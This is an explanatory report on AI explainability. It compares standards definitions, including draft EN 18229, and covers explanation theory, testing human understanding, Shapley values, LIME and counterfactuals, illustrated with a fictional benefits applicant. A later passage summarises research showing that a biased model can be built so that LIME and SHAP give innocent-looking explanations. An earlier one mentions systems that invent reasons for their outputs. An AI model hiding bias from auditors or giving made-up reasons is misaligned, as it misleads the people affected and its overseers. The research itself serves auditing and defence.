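European standards on these subjects could gain more legal weight under the AI Act, which will take full effect in 2028 according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A standard is harmonised if the European Commission requested it and has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a harmonised standard can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers.

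The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting EN 18229, a series on AI trustworthiness, and their plans for it have changed several times. The Serbian standards body, ISS, has a record of an earlier version in which Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) still listed Part 3 as "Transparency and human oversight". The subjects now have separate parts.

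Part 1, on logging, went out for enquiry in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 2, on transparency, as a draft with terminology, requirements and guidance for organizations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft of Part 3, on human oversight, came out on 7 August 2026, and the German standards body DIN gives 7 October as the end of the public enquiry.

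Part 3 comes closest to explainability. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a clause on "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools", with subclauses on support and training material for "designated persons", who appear to be the people overseeing the system. Other clauses cover functions for disregarding, overriding or reversing an output, and testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. No heading mentions explanations for people like Ms A, and in the benefits office the draft would mainly help the caseworker who sees "0.70" and has to decide what to do.

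The first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management and includes none of this. The Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on 27 November for more transparency in how the standards organizations develop AI standards.

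### The definitions compared

Where a document uses the words "why" and "how", the table uses them the same way. In the other rows, the answer is inferred from the document's definition or scope.

| Standard | What is explained | To whom | "Why" or "how" | Must it be true to the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Important factors influencing results | Humans | Why | Implied by "influencing" |
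| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Reasons for behaviour | A given human audience | Either | Yes for a rationale, no for a justification |
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Mechanisms (explainability); meaning of the output (interpretability) | Operators, overseers and users | How (explainability); why (interpretability) | Implied for mechanisms |
| NIST IR 8312, by Phillips and colleagues | Outputs, processes or both | Intended recipients | Either | Yes |
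| IEEE 7001 | Causes of an action | Stakeholders | Why | Yes, as honesty |
| ETSI TS 104 224 | An action, with the data and processing behind it | Lay readers; developers and others in the supply chain | Mostly how | Yes for logged evidence |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Information about the system | Stakeholders | Neither | No test for explanations |
| prEN 18229-2 (draft) | Transparency of AI systems | Open in its scope | Open in its scope | Open in its scope |
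| prEN 18229-3 (draft) | Outputs, for human oversight | Designated persons | What the output means | No heading on this |

In 2023, Nannini, Balayn and Leon Smith reviewed policies and standards on explainability in the EU, the US and the UK, and found that policies often relied on vague notions of explanation. Some of the vocabulary has since become much more precise. TS 6254, which had not been published at the time, has separate terms for the grounds on which a system acted and grounds that would merely have been sufficient. ETSI's document, then a group report, became a technical specification in March 2025.

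The standards bodies haven't agreed on what "explanation" means, and a law or contract can use the word without choosing a definition. If the benefits office promises Ms A an explanation without naming a standard, it can tell her either what raised her score or something else that would have been enough for a review.

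## Human understanding as the test of an explanation

Both ISO/IEC definitions of explainability depend on human understanding, so whether Ms A has received an explanation depends partly on whether she understands what the office tells her. If she reads its letter twice and still doesn't know why the office picked her, it has given her information but not an explanation.

### A definition with places to fill

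In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) collected 229 papers and discussed the competing definitions of explainability with six philosophers and psychologists. They found several complementary definitions instead of one, and proposed a template for software engineers to adapt. Under this template, a system is explainable to an addressee A, for an aspect X and in a context C, exactly when some explainer can give A information that enables A to understand X in C.

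The aspect could be a single decision, the system's accuracy or its internals. The context includes the task, the surroundings, the time the person has and how much is at stake. In the benefits office, the aspect and context would differ for each of three people.

| | Ms A | Her caseworker | An auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect | Why the office selected her | Whether to rely on this score | Whether the office selects people on proper grounds |
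| Context | At home, with a letter to answer | A queue of files, a few minutes for each | Several weeks, with access to the model |
| Explainer | The office | The software's screen and her trainer | The supplier's developers |
| Information | The two facts, and that neither alone would have led to a review | Where the two facts came from, and how often such records are wrong | The score table, review rates by district and the outcomes of past reviews |

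One text can't serve all three. A file long enough for the auditor would make the two facts Ms A needs hard to find, and the caseworker wouldn't have time to read it. Shortening the file wouldn't help Ms A much either, because a summary of review rates across thousands of applicants contains nothing about her address.

The readers also need different depths of understanding. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) use the example of a light switch. Someone with a functional understanding knows that flipping the switch turns on the bulb, while someone with a structural understanding knows about the circuit and can apply that knowledge to other devices. A functional understanding is enough for Ms A, as long as she knows that correcting her address would bring her score below 0.50. The auditor may need to know how the program compares addresses, in case it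 fails for everyone on a newly built street.

The template already excludes false explanations, because Ms A has to understand an aspect of the system, not just the letter. If the office falsely tells her that the program selected her because of the date of her application, she can understand every word and still not understand why it selected her. *In Terms of Explainability* nevertheless proposes adding correctness to the definition explicitly, which would be safer in a contract.

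Even a perfect letter can fail if the reader is exhausted or believes nothing the office writes, but it would be odd to call the system unexplainable for that reason. An earlier definition by Köhl and colleagues avoids this problem by referring to any representative of a target group, meaning someone with the background knowledge and mental capacity typical of that group. *In Terms of Explainability* adopts this idea, but requires only that an explanation "contributes to" understanding. This requirement is easy to meet because almost any true and relevant sentence contributes something.

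### "Why this rather than that?"

Ms A's question, "Why did you pick me?", could mean several things. According to AcaWiki's *The pragmatic theory of explanation*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen divided a why-question into three parts: the topic (the fact in question), a contrast class of alternatives to it, and a relevance relation, which determines what would count as an answer. In a story from van Fraassen's *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), a man says he made his tower 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old when he built it. That is a good answer for a guest who is curious about his purpose, but a planning inspector who wants to know why the tower is taller than the permit allows would need a different one.

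In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton focuses on contrastive explanations, which explain why one thing happened rather than another. In his example of a famine in India, a drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it happened in India rather than in other countries. Both were causes, but each explains only one of the contrasts. Lipton proposes that a contrastive explanation has to cite a cause that made the difference, which usually means a cause with no counterpart in the comparison case, which philosophers call the foil.

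Suppose Ms A's neighbour also had a recent income change, but his address matches, so his score is 0.30. If she asks why the office picked her rather than him, the answer is the address mismatch. The income change mattered just as much to her result, but it can't explain the difference because he had one too. Her sister has a mismatch but a steady income, and scores 0.20, so the income change explains the difference between the sisters. Last year Ms A had neither a mismatch nor an income change, and scored 0.10. If she asks why the office is reviewing her now and didn't then, the answer has to include both.

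Lipton thinks that comparisons with other people are often a substitute for what we would really like to know, which is how the same case would have looked if the outcome had been different. Nobody can observe that in ordinary life. With a computer program, the office can come close by rerunning Ms A's application with different inputs until it no longer leads to a review.

The office still has to guess which foil she has in mind, since people often leave it out. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research from philosophy and psychology, treats this as a practical difficulty for AI systems. The obvious default, "rather than no review", is impractical when a system has many inputs. Miller reports Lipton's argument that a question of that form amounts to asking for all the causes, which would be manageable with two inputs but not with 300. Comparing Ms A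 with a typical applicant whom the office did not review would probably work better, because people tend to ask about what strikes them as abnormal.

Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, argue that people sometimes ask out of curiosity how a fact came about and want the whole chain of causes. A journalist writing about the office might ask for that reason. Someone facing a fraud review is more likely to want to know why she was selected when others were not.

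### Why a complete list can explain less

A complete list of the causes of Ms A's review would include her decision to apply, the office's decision to buy the software and the server's electricity supply. The same kinds of causes apply to applicants whom the office never reviewed, so listing them doesn't help her see why it reviewed her and not them. Miller concludes that people rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event, and instead select one or two causes as the explanation.

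Irrelevant details can also weaken the effect of relevant ones. In an experiment that Miller describes, the psychologists Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's average grade. Some participants were told only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others were also given irrelevant facts about him, and their predictions were less extreme in both directions. In a later study, the researchers told some participants that the facts had been picked at random, and the effect disappeared. This suggests that people normally assume that what they are told is relevant.

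Neither experiment involved explanations of an algorithm, but the same assumption would cause a problem with a letter that lists 30 fields from Ms A's file. If the list includes her telephone number, she may reasonably think that the number had something to do with the review.

Miller also describes explanation as social, meaning that it depends on what the explainer thinks the other person already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about a young man, George, charged with assault after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to someone else. Participants tended to mention the circumstances of the fight when the listener supposedly knew about George, and to mention George when the listener supposedly knew the circumstances. Ms A knows that her income changed but probably doesn't know that the office has a different address on file, so a good letter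 would give more space to the address mismatch.

Selection is risky because the office chooses what to include. It could mention the income change and leave out an address error that was its own fault. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get people to do something positive. That might be tolerable for an app that encourages exercise, but it would be a bad rule for a public office, where Ms A needs the actual grounds to contest them.

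The foil, meaning the case an applicant compares her own with, limits how much the office can leave out. If Ms A wants to know why she is under review when a typical applicant is not, the letter should include every difference that mattered to that contrast and say how they worked together. For her, that means two facts and one sentence about how they combined.

### Feeling informed and being informed

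Suppose the office writes that it selected Ms A "because your application met the criteria for review". The sentence has the form of an explanation and may satisfy her, but she could have written it before reading the letter, so it gives her no new information about why she was selected.

In a formal account that Miller summarizes, Halpern and Pearl represent what a person knows by the set of situations she still considers possible. An explanation has to rule some of them out. Before the letter arrives, Ms A might think that the cause was her income, her address, the two together or the date she applied. The empty sentence rules out none of these, while a letter stating that her income and address together raised her score rules out all but one.

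Her own opinion is a poor guide to which kind of letter she received. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Rozenblit and Keil, who tested people's understanding of everyday objects by having them produce explanatory diagrams. People systematically overrated how well they understood the objects. Even domain experts can be vastly overconfident about explanation methods they helped design, according to earlier research cited in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025).

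A false explanation can do more damage than an empty one, because it gives the reader something to act on. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) argue in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* that a system that invents reasons could be worse than one that gives none. A computer's apparent neutrality may add to the problem. In a study by Dodd and Bradshaw, also in Miller's review, people read accounts of a car accident that contained false presuppositions. They later recalled these as facts if the account came from a neutral bystander, but not if it came from the driver. Applicants who see the software as neutral may accept its mistakes in the same way, although the study didn't test that.

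### What a reader should be able to do

A better check is to ask the reader new questions. Miller cites the philosopher Michael Scriven's point that recalling what one has been told doesn't demonstrate understanding. Speith and colleagues develop a similar idea for AI. They define understanding through a range of abilities, of which the lowest is recognizing what an output refers to and the highest is designing a system. Those in between include assessing whether an output is adequate, predicting what the system will do and intervening to change the result.

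Researchers have already used such tests. According to Speith and colleagues, participants in a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues predicted how models would classify cases they had not seen before, and a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested prediction. Piltaver and colleagues asked people to work out which values in a decision tree would have to change to alter its classification. Ribeiro and colleagues evaluated LIME by asking participants to choose between equally accurate models that relied on different strategies, and to find out why a model was failing.

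Prediction is the easiest ability to test, but the results can mislead. In the score table, only one of the four rows leads to a review. If the office asks Ms A about the other three, she can get full marks by answering "no review" every time. She could also predict every result correctly from a false rule, like the one about shared housing that happened to match the reviews.

Questions about how a change would affect the result are therefore more revealing. The office could ask Ms A whether correcting her address would be enough to avoid a review. The correct answer is yes, because her score would fall to 0.30. A reader who believes that each fact counted against her separately might well say no. The office could then ask whether moving house would lower her score if the mismatch stayed on file, which would identify a reader who believes the false rule about housing.

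The most useful test for the caseworker is probably to plant errors. The office could give her twenty files, five of them with outdated addresses, and count how many of the five she sets aside and how many correct files she rejects by mistake. Only asking her whether the explanations are helpful could be misleading, because the literature that Chazette and colleagues reviewed shows that explanations can also lead people to agree with a system's wrong suggestions.

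Decision quality needs to be measured separately. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, uses the term "complementary team performance" for cases where a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Suppose the software judges 80 of 100 files correctly, a caseworker alone judges 70 correctly, and the two together judge 77 correctly. The software has helped her, but the office would have made fewer mistakes by using the software alone. If she improved only by accepting the software's answers more often, she learned nothing from the explanations about when the software is wrong.

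### How seldom researchers test people

Suh and colleagues searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people.

That figure is probably too low. The search terms did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of research, so the search could miss a paper whose abstract used only that phrase. It would also miss experiments that the abstract didn't mention. Suh and colleagues reply that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7 per cent. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had evaluated the method with users, almost thirty times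 their own figure. The two samples differ, so neither number is a reliable estimate for the whole field, but in both, a large majority of papers did no testing with people.

There are still many studies to learn from. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, found 100 relevant articles on user studies of explainability in systems such as search engines and recommenders. The quality of the tests is a bigger worry than their number. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Even if half of all readers would fail to understand an explanation, three picked at random would all understand it one time in eight.

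Many of the evaluations also asked participants only whether they thought something was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as a text with grammatical errors. The office's empty sentence could do well in such a test. A paper can therefore report a successful human evaluation without showing that anyone learned how the system reached its results.

Explanations also do not always help. Chazette and colleagues listed 57 qualities that explainability may affect, and found reports of both benefits and harms for several. Explanations can help people judge faster by giving them the information they need, or slow them down because they have to read it. They can improve someone's choice of product, but also confuse or distract people.

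### What "humans can understand" would require

The evidence gives little reason to accept a supplier's claim that people can understand an explanation just because it is plainly worded or a test reader was satisfied with it. Even if a contract requires nine out of ten applicants to understand the letter, it is hard to check whether they do unless the contract also specifies what they should be able to do after reading it.

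The benefits office could recruit 50 people who resemble its applicants, give them invented cases with letters, and ask what would have prevented the review. If 45 answer correctly, the share among all such applicants is probably between 79 and 96 per cent, so the office can't quite be sure that nine out of ten would answer correctly. It should also put the same questions to another 50 people who receive only the empty sentence. If 40 of them also answer correctly, most of the correct answers in the first group came from what people already knew or could guess, and the letter added little.

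## Factors that influence a result

Before the benefits office can test whether applicants understand its letters, it must work out which facts raised a score and by how much. ISO/IEC calls this kind of answer a feature-based explanation, which explains what a model does in terms of its input features.

The basic way to check whether an input influenced a result is to change it, keep the other inputs the same and run the model again. Ms A's score of 0.70 falls to 0.20 without the income change and to 0.30 without the address mismatch, so both facts influenced it.

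Saying how much each fact contributed is harder. Removing the income change lowers the score by 0.50, and removing the mismatch lowers it by 0.40. Those add up to 0.90, but her score is only 0.60 above that of an applicant with neither fact. The totals differ because the two facts interact, and that interaction accounts for 0.30 of her score. Removing the facts one at a time counts the interaction twice, and adding each fact alone to an applicant with neither leaves it out.

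### Shapley values

The Shapley value counts the interaction between features exactly once. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. In AI, the features are the players and the score is the proceeds. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a feature's Shapley value as the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

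With two facts there are only two orders. The starting point here is an applicant with neither fact, who scores 0.10.

| Order | Income change adds | Address mismatch adds | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income change first | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Address mismatch first | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The income change therefore contributes 0.35 and the mismatch 0.25, and together they account for the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.70. The general formula is:

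φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. The term v(S) is how far the score rises above the starting point when the features in S have Ms A's values and the rest keep their starting values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i. With two features it is always one half, so the contribution of the income change is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.35.

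No other rule has all four of these properties. The contributions add up to the total. Two features that always make the same difference get the same amount. A feature that never makes any difference gets zero. If one game is the sum of two others, each feature's contribution in that game is the sum of its contributions in the other two.

These properties help explain why the method is so popular, but they apply only once someone has defined the game. Merrick and Taly found that several tools relying on the same uniqueness result gave very different contributions for the same input, even when calculated exactly. Defining the game includes choosing which output to explain. Suppose the office explains the review instead of the score, counting a review as 1 and no review as 0. Neither fact alone leads to a review, but both together do, so each contributes 0.5 and the income change no longer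 looks more important than the address.

Most tools estimate the values from a sample, because an exact calculation has to consider every set of features, and a model with 30 features has over a billion. Sampling isn't always necessary. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a method called TreeSHAP computes exact values efficiently for models built from decision trees. When tools do sample, the error can be large. Merrick and Taly explained a forecast of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour by comparing it with 100 randomly chosen cases. The estimated contribution of the hour of the day was −10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −36 to 15, so it was unclear whether the hour had raised or lowered the forecast.

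### Compared with whom?

The figures of 0.35 and 0.25 come from comparing Ms A with an applicant who has neither an income change nor a mismatch. The office could instead compare her with her neighbour, who had an income change but no mismatch and scores 0.30. Their income values are the same, so the income change would contribute 0 and the mismatch would contribute the whole difference of 0.40.

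| Ms A compared with | Their score | Income change | Address mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with neither fact | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| An applicant with only an income change | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| An applicant with only an address mismatch | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |

Every row is correct. The top row explains why Ms A scored 0.70 when someone with nothing unusual on file scores 0.10, and the middle row explains why she scored so much higher than her neighbour. Her income change mattered even though its contribution in the middle row is zero, because without it she would have avoided the review. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) lists the assumption that a feature with zero contribution is irrelevant among the common mistakes in reading such explanations.

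Many tools compare a case with an average over many people instead of with one person. Merrick and Taly proved that, for a broad family of these tools, the result is the average of the one-to-one comparisons. Suppose that of 100 earlier applicants, 70 had neither an income change nor a mismatch, 20 had only an income change and 10 had only a mismatch. Their average score is 0.15. Against that average, Ms A's income change contributes 0.295 and her mismatch 0.255. But no applicant scores 0.15, so she can't picture the person she is being compared with. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* (2020) makes this objection in general. It interprets Shapley values as explaining why the model gave this output rather than its average output, and notes that there may be no case with the average output.

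*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that even in a linear formula, a feature's contribution depends on how far its value lies from the feature's mean. If a rent formula adds 200 euros for a balcony and 40 per cent of flats have one, the balcony contributes 200 × (1 − 0.4), or 120 euros, to the estimate for a flat that has one. If the mean is taken over a block where every flat has a balcony, the balcony contributes nothing.

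An average can also include people who are irrelevant to the question. Merrick and Taly examined a loan application a model had rejected. When they compared the applicant with all applicants, credit score, income and debt ratio each contributed 0.00 to the estimated risk of default. When they compared the applicant only with accepted applicants, the three factors contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, in a total score of 0.28. Someone who asks why the lender refused the loan probably has the accepted applicants in mind. Merrick and Taly therefore want the person asking to choose the comparison group, rather than leave it to the software's default setting.

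### What would have avoided the review

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the facts that would have changed the result. Ms A's result has two such explanations, because removing either fact alone would have brought her score below 0.50.

Bordt and colleagues regard counterfactual explanations as one of the few kinds of post hoc explanation with a clear meaning, because the question they answer is obvious. People can also read them without special training. But each one applies only to a single case. Correcting an address would end Ms A's review, but an applicant scored by a more complicated model might need to change three other things as well.

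Working out counterfactuals from Shapley values gives wrong answers. Subtracting the mismatch's contribution of 0.25 from Ms A's score of 0.70 suggests that she would score 0.45 with a correct address, when she would really score 0.30. The mistake does no harm here because both figures are below the threshold of 0.50. If the threshold were 0.40, it would lead her to believe that correcting the address was pointless. Sarpong and Commey report that published studies have made the same kind of mistake, treating a contribution as the amount by which the prediction would change.

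Counterfactual explanations also have a selection problem. If a model has hundreds of features, there may be thousands of ways to get a different result, and the smallest change may be impossible to make. Ms A can have her address corrected, but she can't undo a change in her income. A counterfactual also doesn't show how much each change contributed when several things change at once. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) combines the two approaches by dividing the difference in result between a case and its counterfactual among the features. It does this partly because a feature can be weak alone but decisive in combination with others. Ms A's mismatch, for example, contributes 0.10 by itself and 0.40 once her income has changed.

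### LIME's local approximation

LIME explains a model's result for one case using a simple formula that roughly matches the model near that case. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes how the method makes altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. LIME then fits a linear formula with few terms to the results and uses its coefficients as the explanation.

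The choice of weights can change the coefficients substantially, as a miniature version with the score table shows. If all four rows count equally, the best-fitting formula has coefficients of 0.35 for the income change and 0.25 for the mismatch. These equal the Shapley values, though with more than two features the two usually differ. If a row's weight halves with each fact that differs from Ms A's, the coefficients become 0.40 and 0.30. If the row with neither fact gets no weight, they become 0.50 and 0.40, and the formula then predicts an impossible score of −0.20 for an applicant with neither fact.

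These are all correctly calculated approximations over neighbourhoods of different sizes, and someone has to choose the size. Slack and colleagues note that LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb, while KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also fits a linear formula, derives them from game theory so that the results have the properties of Shapley values.

### Inputs that go together

To calculate Shapley values, the analyst must decide what the score would be if a feature were absent. When features are correlated, there are two reasonable ways to do this, and they can give different results about whether a feature matters at all.

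Merrick and Taly use the example of a program that screens applicants for a removal company and recommends every man and no women. In their data, 90 per cent of applicants are men and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the recommendation is 0.10 above the average. One version of SHAP fills in absent features with values typical of people who share the known ones. Knowing that someone lifts well is enough to predict a recommendation, so this version attributes 0.05 each to lifting and being a man, although the program does not use lifting. KernelSHAP draws the absent values from all applicants, and attributes 0.10 to being a man and 0 to lifting.

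Drawing from the whole pool is the better choice for Ms A, who wants to know what the program used against her. Otherwise a letter could give shared housing as a reason, even though the model doesn't record it, just because people in shared housing often have mismatches. But drawing from the whole pool can produce combinations that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of pension contributions, and the model's output for such a person may be meaningless. Sarpong and Commey recommend this approach as the default for data in tables, with a discussion of the alternative where two columns are inherently linked.

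Even with a sensible choice of comparison group, the numbers can understate a discriminatory rule. If the removal company's program recommends only men who lift well, it treats the two features alike, but KernelSHAP gives 0.45 to lifting and only 0.05 to being a man. Most people in the comparison group are men, so being a man rarely changes the recommendation.

Correlation between features also makes their measured importance depend on chance differences in training. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, remain stable when the model is retrained, and rank every feature. Suppose income and debt ratio carry much the same information. Training may produce a model that relies mostly on income or, with a different random seed, an equally good one that relies mostly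 on debt ratio. A ranking that is faithful to both models and always places one feature above the other has to change between them. Caraker and colleagues found rankings that were unstable in this way in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to average the importance over at least 25 separately trained models and report ties where the data can't separate two features. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter for predicting fraud, but it would be wrong for Ms A's letter, because only one of those models scored her. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP computes each model's Shapley values correctly, and their theorem concerns importance across a model's results in general.

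The type of model can affect an explanation as much as the random seed does. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) studied 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have substantially different feature contributions. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but models of different types, such as tree-based and linear models, often did not. A supplier's choice between two equally accurate products can therefore change which facts appear in applicants' letters.

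### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known mathematical result against factor explanations. It proves that, for reasonably flexible models, a method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at showing how the model behaves near the case. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns add up to the difference between the result and the reference result. It is linear if the contributions to a sum of two models are the sums of the contributions to each model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from the reference to the case.

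Suppose a model's score depends only on weekly working hours, and is 0.10 for someone who works none and 0.40 for someone who works 20. A complete method has to give the hours a contribution of 0.30. But the score might rise steadily with hours, or it might peak at 0.60 at 15 hours and be falling by 20. The contribution is 0.30 in both cases, so an applicant who works 20 hours can't tell from it whether working one more hour would raise or lower her score.

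The theorem applies only if the class of models is rich enough to include such bends, which neural networks easily are, and the inputs can take many values. The reference must also lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. The theorem doesn't cover linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere, or questions about a vanishingly small change, because the slope at that point is enough to answer them. It also doesn't apply to Ms A's two yes-or-no facts, because their four combinations leave no room for hidden bends. It would apply to a larger model that reads her income in euros.

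Later papers sometimes overstate the result. Caraker and colleagues, for example, summarize it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. The theorem rules out relying on the contributions alone to infer something else, such as whether a slightly higher income would help. It doesn't make them false as a division of the difference between the model's output and a reference output.

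Defenders can reply, as Sarpong and Commey argue, that failures of this kind occur when someone uses a method to answer a question it was not designed for. The mathematical point is fair, but it leaves unanswered one of the main things applicants want to know. Bilodeau and colleagues more usefully suggest defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. To find out whether one more hour of work would help, for example, the office can run the model again with an hour added.

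Shapley values face a separate criticism about ranking, which also applies to yes-or-no inputs. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that current SHAP scores can mislead the people who rely on them. They propose a new definition instead of abandoning Shapley values, and report preliminary experiments that support it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that misleading scores also arise in models that output numbers, and adds that the popular SHAP tool worsens the problem because it only approximates the values.

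### When methods disagree

Data scientists encounter these choices when their explanation tools contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described two explanations, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and one in which it counted against refusing it.

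Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models. Almost all the interviewees had considered the raw numbers incomparable between methods, so the researchers measured agreement on which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. If two methods each list five top features and share three, their feature agreement is 0.6. The methods often disagreed, across types of model and data. When 24 data scientists were shown pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they had no way of deciding.

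Sarpong and Commey reply that methods that compute different quantities should not be expected to agree. Before calling a difference a disagreement, they would check that both methods explain the same output using the same features and reference, that they treat absent features the same way, and that neither has a large sampling error. By this standard, the rows of the comparison table for Ms A do not conflict. But Bordt and colleagues point out that the methods are all meant to measure which features are important. If their results differ this much, they can't all be measuring the same thing, and a reader who sees only the word "important" can't tell which quantity was measured.

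Newer work tries to make use of disagreement between explanations. *GRANITE* (2026) traces it to dependence and interactions between features, and looks for groups of cases where explanations agree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement as a warning not to trust a single explanation without further checks. It also cautions that methods that agree closely can all be wrong, so an office can't validate a letter just by running a second tool.

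### Innocent explanations for biased models

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest supplier could build a model that discriminates in its real decisions while LIME and SHAP give innocent-looking explanations of it. Using data on criminal defendants, US communities and German borrowers, they built models that decided purely by race or gender. According to the paper, standard versions of the tools did not identify those attributes as important in any of the test cases.

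This is strong evidence against using such explanations as proof that a model is fair. It doesn't show that the tools fail in the same way on ordinary models, because Slack and colleagues designed theirs to produce misleading explanations. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to make the methods harder to fool. Sarpong and Commey recommend running the tools only on realistic inputs, although that usually requires another model, which also needs checking.

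Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are the wrong tool for detecting bias, and that an auditor should simply use existing measures of fairness. In the data on defendants, the biased model labelled every African-American high-risk and nobody else, so counting its decisions by race would have exposed the bias at once, whatever the explanations showed. Ms A can't make that count from her own letter, so someone with access to many decisions has to do it.

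### What the letter can claim

A factor explanation can correctly state how much of the difference between a result and a stated reference certain inputs account for. The office could write to Ms A that her score was 0.60 higher than that of an applicant with neither a recent income change nor an address mismatch, and that the income change accounts for 0.35 of the difference and the mismatch for 0.25. It should add that she would have avoided the review if either fact had been absent, because she can't reliably work that out from the contributions.

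The letter shouldn't suggest that income changes lead to fraud or that the model treats people fairly. It also doesn't describe how the program works internally, because any program that gave the same four scores would produce the same contributions.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers that covers the output explained, the reference, the treatment of absent features, the sampling error and the known weaknesses of the method. In their credit model example, they disclose under the last item that income and debt ratio are correlated at 0.71, so the method understates their joint effect. Most of this belongs in a technical record for auditors. Ms A needs the reference in her letter, because whoever chooses it can remove a factor from the explanation. If a clerk's typing error caused her address mismatch, and the office compared her with someone who also had a mismatch,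 the letter would correctly give the address a contribution of zero, and she would have no reason to look for the error.

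## The internal mechanism behind a result

The contributions in Ms A's letter can't tell her what the software did with her two facts. Two short programs show the gap exactly.

The lookup program stores the four scores and returns the one that matches the applicant. The signal program has an extra step. It counts each fact as 1 if true and 0 if false, then multiplies them, which gives 1 only for applicants with both. Its developers call this product "probably moved abroad", on the theory that someone with a new income and an address that doesn't match may have left the country. The program then calculates:

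score = 0.10 + 0.20 × income change + 0.10 × address mismatch + 0.30 × probably moved abroad

| Income change | Address mismatch | Probably moved abroad | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 + 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 + 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 | 0.70 |

The two programs produce the same result for every input they can receive. In both, Ms A's facts have Shapley values of 0.35 and 0.25, and she would have avoided the review if one of the facts had been absent. But the signal program has an extra step that the lookup program lacks. That step was decisive, since without the 0.30 it added she would have scored 0.40. A mechanism explanation, which describes the internal steps from input to result, would therefore differ between the two programs.

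### Implementation invariance

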